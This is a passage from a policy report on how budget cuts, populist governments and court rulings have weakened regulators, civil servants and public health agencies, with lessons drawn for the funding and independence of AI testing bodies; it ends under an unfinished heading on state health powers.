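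Inspections fell too. In 2011 the HSE was considering cutting unannounced visits by up to a third, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Workplace injury expert voices concern over HSE inspections*. The following year the government limited routine inspections to high-risk sites, a change that would mean 11,000 fewer inspections a year, according to Eurofound's *Government cuts health and safety inspections* (2012). The HSE later gained new duties, including chemicals regulation after Brexit and building safety after the Grenfell Tower fire. In the Work and Pensions Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the HSE's leaders said they had no proactive campaign in agriculture, although farming, forestry and fishing together had the highest rate of fatal injuries.

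Even so, workplace deaths have stayed at around 150 a year for about a decade. Ministers said in another answer on Parallel Parliament that new methods had kept the HSE effective with fewer inspectors. The number of deaths supports that claim, but work-related lung disease and hearing loss can take decades to appear. Similarly, a few years without an AI catastrophe would be only weak evidence that governments were testing models well enough.

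The Environment Agency, which enforces pollution rules in England, lost an even larger share of its grant for environmental protection. The grant fell from about £120 million in 2010 to about £40 million a decade later. Companies' permit fees still paid for some routine checks, but the agency relied on the grant to respond to pollution incidents and prosecute polluters.

### American regulators

The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) annual budget initially rose, from $7.6 billion in the 2009 fiscal year to $10.3 billion in 2010, according to official EPA figures. Republicans then won the House of Representatives and demanded smaller deficits, and by 2013 the EPA's budget was down to $7.9 billion. Its workforce fell from 17,278 in 2010 to 14,779 in 2016.

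The EPA carried out 21,269 inspections and similar checks in 2010 but only 10,687 in 2018, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Compliance Monitoring Activities, Enforcement Actions, and Enforcement Results Generally Declined* (2020). Its enforcement budget fell by only 22 per cent over the same period after inflation. The office's *Resource Constraints, Leadership Decisions, and Workforce Culture Led to a Decline* (2021) gives some reasons for the difference. Many inspectors had to take on other work, such as preparing cases, and managers said that less experienced people had replaced departing experts. Leaders also concentrated on the most serious polluters, much as the FBI dropped small frauds, and big cases need longer inspections. The fall in inspections therefore overstates the loss of work, but 71 per cent of the enforcement staff surveyed said there weren't enough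 people to do inspections in 2017 and 2018.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also put it in charge of most of the market in swaps, in which two parties exchange payments, for example a fixed interest rate for a variable one. In 2012 its chairman, Gary Gensler, said that Congress had added a $300 trillion swaps market to a futures market of about $37 trillion. These sums are the amounts used to calculate payments, which are far larger than the money at risk, so the CFTC's work probably didn't grow ninefold. But it clearly grew much faster than the CFTC's staff, which at 710 was only 10 per cent larger than at its peak in the 1990s.

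The Hill's *Regulator* reports that Congress raised the CFTC's budget from $195 million to $215 million, although President Obama had proposed $315 million. The agency had 715 staff by 2016, but *Commissioner Quintenz warns grim budget* (2018) reports a warning that it would soon be able to afford only 636.

| Regulator | Measure | 2010 | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | Government grant | £228m | £126m (2019) | −45% |
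| Environment Agency | Environmental protection grant | about £120m | about £40m (2020) | −67% |
| EPA | Enforcement budget, 2018 prices | $686m | $534m (2018) | −22% |
| EPA | Inspections and similar checks | 21,269 | 10,687 (2018) | −50% |
| CFTC | Budget | $169m | $250m (2017) | +48% |
| CFTC | Staff | 680 | 715 (2016) | +5% |

The CFTC still finished most of its Dodd-Frank rules by the end of 2013, so a small agency can write many rules under pressure. But checking that companies obey them takes staff every year. An AI testing body could face the same problem if legislators gave it enforcement powers without the money to use them.

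### Forced cuts and chosen cuts

A cut forced by a slump should follow a fall in tax revenue, affect most unprotected agencies about equally, and end when the public finances recover. Few of the cuts to regulators' budgets after the 2008 crisis fit that description well.

The HSE's grant fell after the slump. It was due to fall by 35 per cent, while the 2010 spending review was cutting departments by an average of 19 per cent. The government thought that safety rules burdened businesses, and in January 2012 the prime minister, David Cameron, promised to kill off Britain's "health and safety culture". The slump may explain why the grant was cut, but these views probably help explain the size of the cut.

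The EPA's enforcement budget fell by $116 million between 2006 and 2018, after inflation. The agency's whole budget shrank by 7 per cent, which would have cut enforcement funding by about $45 million if enforcement's share had stayed the same. The other $71 million came from a fall in that share, so more than half of the loss reflects decisions about how the EPA should spend its budget. In 2017 the agency's leaders also chose to leave more enforcement to the states.

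According to the CFTC's *Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Appropriations Subcommittee on Financial Services*, the agency's staff fell from 634 in 1992 to a low of about 440 in 2007 and 2008. CFTC budget records show that Congress gave it 72 per cent of what it asked for in 2007, when the economy was still growing, and 88 per cent in 2010, after the crisis had exposed weak regulation.

The clearest example of a deliberate budget cut came in 2025, when the United States was not in a recession. EPA's *FY 2026 Budget Overview* (2025) proposed cutting the agency's budget by 54 per cent, but Congress cut it by only about 3 per cent. The Environmental Protection Network's *Staffing Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that EPA's staff had already fallen by about a quarter, from 16,155 in January 2025 to 12,198 in September. An administration can therefore shrink an agency even if Congress keeps most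 of its funding.

The EPA's history also gives a rough idea of how long rebuilding takes. Its workforce fell by 17 per cent between 1980 and 1983, mostly under President Reagan, and didn't pass its 1980 level until 1987. That four-year recovery somewhat supports premise 3, that governments can't rebuild lost capacity in time.

### Budget cuts and disorder in Europe

In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth used data on 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008 to study whether spending cuts cause unrest. They counted riots, demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions reported in The New York Times. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 incidents in years when government spending rose as a share of GDP. They averaged 2.7 when spending fell by more than 3 per cent of GDP, and about 4 when it fell by 5 per cent or more.

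A recession could cause both the cuts and the unrest, so Ponticelli and Voth looked for cuts with another cause. Governments often copy their neighbours. When nearby countries changed spending by 1 per cent of GDP, a country tended to change its own by about half as much the following year. Ponticelli and Voth used the neighbours' earlier decisions to predict each country's cuts, accounting for the neighbours' economic growth. They left out neighbours that had experienced unrest, because protests can spread across borders.

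With this method, the estimated effect of an extra cut of 2.5 per cent of GDP was about 1.7 more incidents per 10 million people. The simpler comparison gave only 0.16. Ponticelli and Voth suggest that politicians avoid cuts when they expect trouble, so the simpler comparison would understate the effect of cuts. That is plausible, but the estimates differ tenfold and neighbours' decisions predicted cuts only moderately well, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

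Tax rises had little or no effect on unrest, and poor growth had less effect than spending cuts. For a country whose economy shrank by 2 per cent, the simpler model predicts about 0.1 incidents per 10 million people if it cut spending by 1 per cent of GDP, and about 0.7 if it cut spending by 10 per cent of GDP. If the economy shrank by 10 per cent and the country cut spending by 1 per cent of GDP, the model predicts about 0.3. If the same pattern holds for job losses caused by AI, the amount of unrest may depend heavily on whether governments respond by cutting public spending.

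The link between cuts and unrest appeared mainly in full democracies, which include most of the countries that now have AI testing bodies. But people protest about cuts to pensions, wages and benefits, and rarely about an inspectorate's budget. The HSE's lost grant was less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of Britain's GDP. Fear of unrest could even make regulators more vulnerable to cuts, because a government that is afraid to cut pensions has to save money elsewhere.

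### Benefit cuts and the Brexit vote

Cuts can also change how people vote. Fetzer (2019), in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, studied the British government's benefit cuts after 2010. The cuts cost working-age adults about £440 a year on average, ranging from £177 in the City of London to £914 in Blackpool, a poor seaside town. Fetzer compared how support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the European Union, changed in areas that lost more and areas that lost less.

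The cuts raised UKIP's vote by between 3.5 and 11.9 percentage points, depending on the estimate. Places that voted for UKIP also tended to vote Leave in 2016, so Fetzer calculates that Leave's share would have been at least 6 points lower without the cuts. The vote was so close that a third of that effect would have changed the result.

One objection is that UKIP might have gained in these places anyway. *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, finds Fetzer's argument fairly convincing but points out that the areas with the largest cuts may already have been moving to the right. The Independent's *Brexit wasn't caused by austerity, and here's the proof* criticises using UKIP's results to measure support for Leave, since many people voted Leave without ever voting for UKIP.

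Fetzer's survey data follow the same people over time, which partly addresses the first objection. After one of the cuts reduced housing benefit for social tenants with a spare bedroom, tenants who lost money became more likely to support UKIP, and some fell behind with their rent. People affected by the benefit cuts also became more likely to say that public officials did not care about them. This is slightly closer to distrust of agencies than the earlier findings about politicians, but it does not measure trust in experts.

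The cuts therefore probably pushed some people towards UKIP, but it is less certain that they decided the referendum. If they did, the HSE is a small example of how cuts can later add to a regulator's work. It lost much of its money under austerity, then had to regulate chemicals as well because of Brexit.

### Whether AI would squeeze budgets

The 2008 crisis reduced both output and employment, but AI could reduce employment while increasing output. Because governments rely heavily on taxes on wages and usually tax profits more lightly, a country might become richer while its government collected less tax.

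For example, suppose a company replaces an employee who costs it $100,000 a year with an AI system that costs $20,000. The job had brought in $30,000 in income and payroll taxes. The company's profit rises by $80,000, which raises $16,800 at a 21 per cent profits tax. The government is $13,200 worse off, and may also have to pay unemployment benefit. It would get some of this back by taxing shareholders and the AI supplier, and faster economic growth could more than make up the rest. If cheaper work allowed the company to expand and earn another $63,000 in profit, the tax on that would cover the $13,200.

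Tax revenue could still arrive too late, because people claim benefits soon after losing their jobs, but AI companies may pay little profits tax while they are spending heavily on data centres. The gains could also go to other countries. If a British firm replaces its staff with an American model, Britain loses the taxes on their wages, while much of the profit from the model goes to an American company. The British government could then find it harder than the American one to pay for oversight, even if the world economy were booming.

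Governments could respond by taxing AI profits or computing power. Ponticelli and Voth's results suggest that raising taxes would be less likely to provoke unrest than cutting spending, though their data don't cover a tax on AI. But AI companies could threaten to move elsewhere.

The US government's AI testing centre gets $10 million a year, about a thousandth of the EPA's budget, so closing it would barely reduce the deficit. If governments neglect such bodies, a shortage of money is unlikely to be the main reason. But an across-the-board cut could still leave a small body without specialists it needs.

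### Who pays for oversight

Congress sets most American regulators' budgets through yearly appropriations. This keeps regulators answerable to elected politicians but exposes them to budget fights. The CFTC can at least send its own budget request directly to Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *When an Agency's Budget Request Does Not Match the President's Request* explains. Legislators can then see when the president wants less for the agency than it thinks it needs, though they don't have to provide more.

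Other regulators charge the companies they oversee. The HSE has done this since 2012 by billing businesses that break safety law for its inspectors' time. The CFTC proposed user fees in 2026, but the futures industry objected that these would be a tax on companies hedging against price changes, according to Roll Call's *CFTC bucks trend, seeks more money from Congress and proposes fees* (2026). A Senate committee has approved a bill that would charge cryptocurrency firms fees based partly on how much they trade, so some of the fee revenue would grow with the regulator's workload.

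Fees might suit frontier AI because the companies are few and rich. Ten companies each paying $10 million a year would provide ten times the US testing centre's current budget. The law would need to make the fees compulsory, since a testing body that relied on voluntary payments might hesitate to publish bad news about the companies that fund it.

The government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 tested these arrangements. The CFTC planned to keep only 31 of its 543 employees working. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, sent home more than 90 per cent of its staff. Industry fees cover its budget, but it needs Congress's permission to spend them. The patent office stayed open because it could legally spend fees it had saved from earlier years. The Food and Drug Administration could continue reviewing medicines for which companies had already paid,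 but couldn't accept new applications that required a fee.

The Federal Reserve and the main federal bank regulators kept working normally because they fund themselves without yearly appropriations. The US AI testing centre doesn't have this protection because it is funded through the Commerce Department. To have the same protection, a fee-funded AI testing body would need the right to spend its fees without waiting for Congress, and preferably enough savings to last several months.

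Even regulators funded outside the annual congressional budget can lose funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created after the 2008 crisis, gets its money from the Federal Reserve so that Congress can't easily cut it off. In February 2025, the bureau's new acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could request by nearly half.

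## Populist governments and independent expert agencies

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau lost funding because the people in power opposed its work. Any government may cut funding for an agency it dislikes, but populist governments have an extra reason to do so. They claim that they alone speak for the people, which leaves little room for unelected officials to tell them that a popular policy won't work.

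### Why populists clash with experts

*COVID-19 kit distribution in six Latin American countries* describes how some populists treat scientific institutions as part of the corrupt elite. *A Costly Commitment*, by Bellodi, Morelli and Vannoni, offers an explanation of why populists replace expert officials that doesn't depend on hostility to experts. Voters who trust politicians let them adjust policy as circumstances change, but voters who have lost that trust prefer simple promises they can easily check, such as stopping immigration or paying a citizenship income. A politician who wins on such a promise has to keep it even if circumstances change. Officials who warn that the policy is unaffordable then become an obstacle, and the politician replaces them with people who will carry it out.

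If this is right, an agency is in most danger when its findings conflict with a promise the government has made. A government that had promised to protect office jobs from AI might be happy for specialists to keep testing whether models give instructions for making anthrax. It would be less happy if it had promised to ban a particular model and the specialists found that model fairly safe. A government that had promised to beat China in AI would dislike advice to delay an American model.

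Governments can control or weaken an agency in several ways:

- They can appoint loyal leaders, or create more political posts above the career staff.
- They can dismiss officials who disagree with them.
- They can reclassify posts so that the people in them lose their job protection.
- They can cut the agency's budget.
- They can edit, delay or cancel what it publishes.
- They can bypass it by giving its decisions to someone else.

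Non-populist governments use all of these too, and some are hard to notice from outside. In August 2025 the US government's personnel office cancelled its annual survey of federal employees, which had run under four administrations, according to the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit. Without the survey, it is harder to find out how the other changes are affecting staff.

### Populist mayors in Italy

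Bellodi and colleagues compared Italian municipalities where a populist candidate for mayor barely won with those where one barely lost. Comparing all towns would be misleading, because those that elect populists may already have worse finances or weaker officials. If a populist wins one town with 50.2 per cent of the vote and loses another with 49.8 per cent, chance could easily have reversed the two results, so the towns are probably similar in most other ways. Statisticians call this method a regression discontinuity design.

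Italy suits the method because it has about 8,000 municipalities and several populist parties, including the League, the Five Star Movement and Brothers of Italy. Bellodi and colleagues found 7,897 contests between 1998 and 2020 in which one populist candidate faced at least one other candidate. The populist won 2,164 of them.

They measured financial outcomes by unpaid bills and the share of public contracts that went over budget. For staff outcomes, they focused on turnover among senior managers, because mayors can appoint some of them on temporary contracts and push others out by taking away their duties. Turnover is the number of managers who left or joined in a year, divided by the total number of managers.

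| Outcome | Average | Effect of electing a populist |
|---|---|---|
| New unpaid bills relative to old ones | 0.59 | +0.02 |
| Bills paid off relative to new unpaid bills | 1.03 | −0.05 |
| Contracts over budget | 9% | +5.3 points |
| Turnover of managers | 0.23 | +0.13 |
| Managers with a degree | 44% | −13.1 points |

The typical municipality with any managers has only four, so the extra turnover amounts to roughly one more manager replaced during a mayor's five-year term. The fall in degrees probably means a loss of expertise, but degrees are a crude measure, since a manager with 20 years' experience may know more than a new graduate.

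Bellodi and colleagues also examined whether mayors pushed managers out or managers chose to go. Forced departures rose, while voluntary ones hardly changed. However, the largest increase was in departures recorded under "other reasons", which make up more than a third of the total, so this result is only suggestive.

The effects remained when Bellodi and colleagues compared only new mayors. This check was needed because populist mayors were 12 percentage points less likely to be incumbents, and any new mayor might want new managers. The effects also remained when the researchers reclassified each right-wing party in turn as non-populist, so no single one of those parties explains the results.

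Some of the other checks are less reassuring. Bellodi and colleagues repeated the analysis with false thresholds, for example by treating a 10-point win as the dividing line. They should rarely have found an effect, but they found one in 17 per cent of these tests. The estimate for new unpaid bills is especially unreliable. Across all the contests, turnover was almost the same under populist mayors (0.22) as under others (0.23), so the large increase appears only in close elections. Close elections are better evidence about causes, but mayors who win easily might behave differently.

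Populist mayors had much less effect on ordinary employees, whom towns generally hire through open competitions on permanent contracts. This suggests job protection works, though mayors also have less reason to replace junior staff.

Coalition partners and courts often restrain national governments, and Bellodi and colleagues expect populists to do less damage where executives have less power. They cite research comparing two cities with populist mayors. The mayor of Padua, Italy, used strong formal powers to restrict immigrants, while the mayor of Wels, Austria, had weaker powers and achieved little. An AI testing body inside a ministry is small and a minister can choose its leaders, so in some ways it is more like an Italian town hall than a national regulator.

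### Political pressure on central banks

Central banks provide the best cross-country evidence, because almost every country has one and researchers can score how much independence the law gives it. Politicians often want lower interest rates before an election, while the bank is supposed to prevent the inflation that can follow.

Binder's *Political Pressure on Central Banks* tracked 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. In an average year, about 10 per cent faced reported political pressure, nearly always to loosen monetary policy. Banks with strong legal independence also faced it often. *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (2024) examined 32 central banks with data on their country's leader and found that pressure was about twice as common under leaders who were at least somewhat populist.

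Populist leaders' public attacks on central banks sometimes work. Central Banking's *Populists can pressure central banks to cut rates, paper finds* reports research by Michael Gavin and Mark Manger, which found that the most populist governments could get central banks to cut interest rates by 0.3 percentage points without changing the law.

Researchers disagree about whether populists also weaken the legal independence of central banks. Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan, in *Populism and central bank independence*, studied about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018. When populism rose within a country, its central bank's legal independence tended to fall, by about 5 points on one index and 12 on another. Thies (2022), in *Populism and Central Bank Independence*, concluded that populism in its current form was not a direct threat, though left-wing populism might reduce legal independence. The two studies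 measure populism differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Scheurer and colleagues did not find that populists were more likely to dismiss central bank governors early. They suggest that dismissal is too visible and may alarm investors, and that pressuring a governor may make dismissal unnecessary. If the same is true of AI oversight, an institute could keep its director and budget while its reports became steadily milder.

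AI testing bodies may have less protection from political pressure than central banks do. When politicians attack a central bank, investors can sell the country's bonds within minutes, which gives the politicians a reason to stop. Nobody would lose money that quickly if a testing body left an awkward finding out of a report.

### Why American officials leave or stop learning

An agency can also lose expertise because its staff choose to leave. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, studied the records of about 3.5 million civilian employees from 1988 to 2011. About 7.7 per cent of senior career executives left in a normal year. In a president's first year, 9.3 per cent left, which is about 110 more departures among 7,000 executives.

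Departures rose further where an agency's mission conflicted with the president's politics, such as at a liberal agency under a Republican. They were also higher in agencies that the president rarely mentioned in the State of the Union speech. Bolton and colleagues estimate that nearly 26 per cent of senior executives in agencies with both disadvantages left during a three-year period that included a change of president, compared with just under 20 per cent in the most favourable conditions.

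Elections made little difference to departures below the most senior level. Experienced staff just below the top were slightly less likely to leave in a president's first year, perhaps because departures above them opened up promotions. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu similarly found no political cycles in the civil service as a whole between 1997 and 2019. However, under both parties, officials who disagreed with their political leaders did worse work, apparently because they were less motivated.

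These studies mostly cover ordinary changes of government rather than populism. They suggest that the civil service used to cope with such changes fairly well, but they offer less evidence about a government that deliberately tries to remove its opponents.

Staff who stay may also stop building their skills. Richardson (2017), in *The Politicization of Federal Agencies and Its Consequences*, uses "politicizing" to mean concentrating influence over policy among political appointees. In a later article, Richardson used a survey of federal executives and found that those who thought their agency was politicised were more likely to leave and less likely to do things that build expertise. Unhappy officials may both notice politicisation more and make less effort, so the survey can't fully establish that politicisation caused these differences.

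Gailmard and Patty (2007) explain the loss of effort with a mathematical model. Learning a specialised government job can take years, and the knowledge may be worth little elsewhere. In the model, officials become experts only if they care about policy and expect legislators to give them enough freedom to use what they learn.

The model also partly supports the populist complaint that officials have political agendas. If only people who care about policy become experts, an expert agency will tend to have strong opinions, and legislators can't get its expertise without also getting some of its politics.

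AI evaluators differ from these officials because their skills are valuable outside government. They would probably keep learning even in a politicised agency, but they could leave for a much better-paid job within weeks. Bolton and colleagues found that federal employees in general were more likely to leave when local unemployment was low, which fits the idea that outside options affect whether staff stay. An AI testing body that lost its influence might therefore lose staff much faster than the agencies in these studies did.

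### Staff cuts and job protection since 2025

The second Trump administration has gone much further than an ordinary change of government. The federal civilian workforce shrank by roughly a tenth in 2025, and many of those who left had accepted several months' pay to resign. The administration also fired about 25,000 probationary workers, who were mostly new to their jobs and had less protection against dismissal. A court found these firings wrongful, but the government appealed, arguing that the workers were "simply out of luck", according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*. Law360's *Unions, Feds Reach Deal In Gov't Shutdown Layoffs Suit* reports that unions have provisionally settled a separate case about layoffs during the 2025 shutdown.

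On 3 June 2026 President Trump signed an order moving about 8,000 employees in policy-related jobs into a new category called Schedule Policy/Career. They lost most of their civil service protections, so the government can now dismiss them much more easily. Agencies had one week to make the change, as Wagner (2026) reports in *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*. Trump first tried this in October 2020 under the name Schedule F, but President Biden cancelled it. The administration had earlier estimated that about 50,000 jobs might qualify, so it could still extend the category to more employees.

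The order could reduce expertise even if the government dismisses few people. Officials who could lose their jobs over an unwelcome report have a reason to soften it, and Gailmard and Patty's model suggests that they will also put less effort into gaining expertise.

The damage may be hard to repair. To attract people who want to serve the public, governments have traditionally offered secure jobs and some autonomy in return for lower pay. Moynihan, in *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity*, argues that once one government breaks this bargain, later governments will struggle to convince recruits that it will last. This supports premise 3, that governments can't rebuild lost capacity in time. A new president could restore the budget in a year but couldn't promise that the next president wouldn't cut it again.

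### The Supreme Court and independent commissions

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American competition and consumer protection law. Its five commissioners come from both parties, and the law allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of these causes, according to the ABA Journal.

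Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that had protected FTC commissioners from removal without cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that decision 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. The majority held that the president must be able to remove officials who use the president's power.

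The ruling threatens many other bodies that Congress set up on the same model. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Trump had also fired Democratic members of agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products. If Congress created a similar commission to license frontier AI models, the president could probably fire its members at will, whatever the law said about their terms.

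### The democratic case for control

Chief Justice John Roberts argued in the majority opinion that the power to remove officials keeps them "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (Democracy Docket, *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). In the conservative commentary *Trump v. Slaughter*, Smith (2026) welcomes the ruling because it applies to any president. If voters elect a government to change how an agency works, it is hard to explain why the previous president's appointees should be able to stop it.

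Some agencies also exceed their powers. In April 2024 the FTC voted to ban nearly all non-compete clauses, which stop workers from moving to a rival firm. The ban would have affected about 30 million people, but a federal judge blocked it that August, ruling that Congress had never given the FTC the authority to issue it. IESE, a business school, warns that central banks invite similar accusations when they take on issues such as climate change and redistribution. An AI testing body could face the same complaint if it moved from measuring whether models help hackers to advising on which jobs AI should do.

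Moynihan accepts that politicised agencies respond more to the president, but argues that they respond less to everyone else. They are slower to answer requests for information from Congress and the public, especially requests from the opposition. Presidents also need capable agencies to write rules, so weakening an agency can prevent a president from keeping promises to voters. Most Americans also seem to want some limit on the president's power to fire civil servants. In the Partnership for Public Service's *State of Trust in Government 2024* (2024), nearly three-quarters opposed letting presidents fire any civil servant for any reason.

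A populist government may also regulate technology companies harshly. The first Trump administration sued Google in October 2020 for illegally protecting its search monopoly, and a judge ruled against the company in 2024. In September 2025 Italy, led by Giorgia Meloni of the Brothers of Italy party, became the first EU country to pass its own broad AI law, with prison sentences for people who spread harmful deepfakes.

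Even so, the Italian law gives the main supervisory roles to the country's digital and cybersecurity agencies, which answer to the government instead of operating independently. A populist government could therefore be strict with AI companies and still let the public see only the findings its ministers had approved. For catastrophic risk, this would be better than no regulation if the ministers took the danger seriously, but worse if they had an interest in hiding it.

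### Which legal protections held

The Federal Reserve kept more protection than the FTC. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, but on the day of the *Slaughter* ruling the Supreme Court decided that she could stay for the time being. It ruled on the narrow ground that the administration had not let Cook argue her case before firing her, as Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. A president who held a proper hearing might succeed in removing a governor. Still, Roberts treated the Federal Reserve as a body that doesn't necessarily exercise the president's power, and an AI regulator would find it hard to claim the same exception.

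The administration has also challenged the separate protections for ordinary civil servants. It argues that Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power, allows it to fire them despite civil service law. Judge Jesse Furman rejected that argument in October 2026 (Wagner, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*, 2026). The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that handles many federal employment disputes, may disagree. In June the full court agreed to hear a case about similar firings (Wagner, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*, 2026).

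Procedural rules have also helped. In early 2026 political appointees at the Federal Labor Relations Authority, which handles disputes between federal agencies and unions, took over some cases from career staff. Judge Denise Casper halted this in June because the agency had acted arbitrarily, according to *Judge halts Trump administration effort to exert political control over union elections* (Wagner, 2026).

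Laws that required the president to have a good reason for removing a commissioner did badly, while laws that required a hearing or a reasoned decision did somewhat better. Schedule Policy/Career shows another weakness. The president could take job protection away from thousands of people by reclassifying their posts, without a new law from Congress.

Courts are also slow. Slaughter waited 15 months after her firing for the final ruling and was out of her job for most of that time. An AI company can release several new models in 15 months. If a government fired the head of an AI testing body, a court might eventually rule the dismissal illegal, but only after companies had released models the body would have tested.

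Congress could make an AI body harder to silence by requiring it to publish every test result within a fixed time, unless the details would help attackers. Ministers or presidents could still replace its leaders, but they would have to break the law openly to hide a finding. State regulators are another safeguard, because they don't exercise the president's power and the president can't fire them under *Slaughter*. UK AISI is part of a ministry, so ministers could change its leaders or its purpose without a new law.

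## Public health agencies during and after COVID-19

Courts can sometimes reinstate a dismissed official but can't restore public trust in an agency. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US agency that tracks diseases and advises people on how to avoid them, is the best-documented case of an expert body losing legitimacy in a crisis. In 2019, 64 per cent of Americans told the polling company Gallup that the CDC was doing an excellent or good job. By September 2026, only 26 per cent did, a record low (Adkins, 2026, *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*).

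The rating fell 24 points between 2019 and 2021, almost entirely because Republicans turned against the agency, and another 14 points after 2024, when Democrats turned against it too.

### Changing advice and costly restrictions

In February 2020 the CDC sent out test kits for the new virus, and many didn't work, so for several weeks nobody knew how far the virus had spread in the United States. Federal health officials were also telling people not to buy masks, partly to save them for hospitals. In April the CDC recommended face coverings for everyone. In May 2021 it told vaccinated people they could stop wearing masks in most places, and in July it reversed that advice for much of the country.

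The faulty kits were clearly an error, but the July reversal came after a new variant, Delta, began infecting more vaccinated people. Someone who wasn't following the research would have found it hard to tell the difference, because the agency seemed to have been wrong in both cases.

The restrictions were also very expensive. American employers cut about 20 million jobs in April 2020 alone. Governors and mayors ordered most of the closures, while the CDC mainly gave advice. CIDRAP's *To regain trust in public health, untangle it from politics*, a commentary from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, notes that the CDC can't physically make anyone isolate or get vaccinated. The agency went further in September 2020 and banned many evictions, but the Supreme Court later ruled that it had exceeded its powers.

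Many people blamed health officials for the closures. *Navigating misinformation and political polarization of COVID-19* quotes an official in Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, who felt the profession had become "a sort of lightning rod for threatening people's freedoms".

### Pressure on the agency's findings

In 2020, political appointees in the health department allegedly tried to edit the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, where the CDC publishes much of its research. GAO's *Experts Identified Safeguards to Help Selected HHS Agencies* (2023) lists this among six alleged cases of interference. In another, the Food and Drug Administration authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 patients in March 2020, allegedly under pressure, and withdrew the authorisation about three months later.

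The allegations involve both parties. Under President Biden, critics claimed that teachers' unions had too much influence over the CDC's advice on reopening schools, and that political pressure led to the relaxed mask advice of May 2021. GAO used the six cases to prompt a discussion among 11 experts and did not determine whether the allegations were true. The experts thought that a politician could properly ask an agency to speed up a project, but not to distort the science behind a decision.

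Interference can reduce trust even if it fails, because readers cannot tell which findings someone has changed. In a September 2020 poll that GAO cites, about four in ten adults said the CDC was paying too much attention to politics when it issued guidelines.

### How opinion split by party

The share of Republicans who rated the CDC's work as excellent or good fell from 70 per cent in 2019 to 16 per cent in 2021. Judging by the overall figures, Democrats' ratings hardly changed.

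Gallup has no figure for 2020, so it is unclear how much of the fall came while President Trump was publicly disagreeing with the CDC and how much came after Biden took office. People often rate an agency lower when the other party runs it, but that can't explain the whole fall. Only 32 per cent of Republicans rated the CDC well in 2026, when Trump was president again and his health secretary had replaced its leaders.

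The pandemic looks much less damaging in polls that ask whether people trust the CDC's health recommendations than in Gallup's, which ask how well the agency is doing its job. *One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, compiles polls in which between 74 and 78 per cent of adults trusted the recommendations from early 2022 to spring 2025. These figures include people who trusted them only "somewhat". Many Americans apparently thought the CDC was performing poorly and still trusted its advice. Trust is probably the more important measure for an agency that relies on people to follow its advice.

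The CDC's Gallup rating stayed at 40 or 41 per cent from 2021 to 2024, although most restrictions had ended by spring 2022. The agency thus recovered almost none of its lost standing in three years, which gives some support to premise 3, that governments can't rebuild lost capacity in time.

### Threats against officials

People also directed their anger at individual officials, most of whom worked for state and local health departments rather than the CDC. *US Adults' Beliefs About Harassing or Threatening Public Health Officials* cites a 2021 survey in which 23 per cent of public health workers reported being bullied, threatened or harassed because of their job. Other surveys put the figure at about 40 per cent for people in leadership positions. The same paper found that the share of adults who thought business closures justified threatening health officials rose from 15 to 21 per cent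 between November 2020 and the summer of 2021.

*Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials* (Ward et al., 2022) combined a survey of local health departments with news reports from March 2020 to January 2021. Of the departments that responded, 57 per cent reported harassment, with at least 1,499 incidents in total. The study also counted 222 officials who left their posts, and 36 per cent of these departures were accompanied by reports of harassment.

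That leaves nearly two-thirds with no reported harassment. Some may have been harassed without reporting it, but others presumably retired, moved to better jobs or were worn out. *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States* used newspaper articles from 2020 to 2023 to identify 28 officials who resigned rather than face more harassment. Newspapers are more likely to cover dramatic resignations than quiet ones, so these articles show that threats drove some officials out but not how many.

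In Kansas, 51 local health officials from 41 of the state's 105 counties left their positions between March 2020 and August 2021, according to *Reasons for Turnover of Kansas Public Health Officials during the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Thirteen of them had been both the health department's administrator and the county's health officer, so a single resignation could leave a county without either.

### The wider loss of staff

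JP Leider and colleagues found that 46 per cent of state and local public health employees working in 2017 had left their organisations by 2021, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health's *Nearly half of all state and local public health employees left*. The de Beaumont Foundation reports that 74 per cent of employees aged 35 or under had left.

More than half of the four-year period came before the pandemic, though the 46 per cent loss of staff is often treated as an effect of COVID-19. The loss works out to about 14 per cent a year, and young people change jobs often even in calm times. Without a figure for an ordinary four-year period, nobody can say how much of the turnover the pandemic caused. It was still serious, because departments lost experienced staff when they most needed them.

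### States cut health powers

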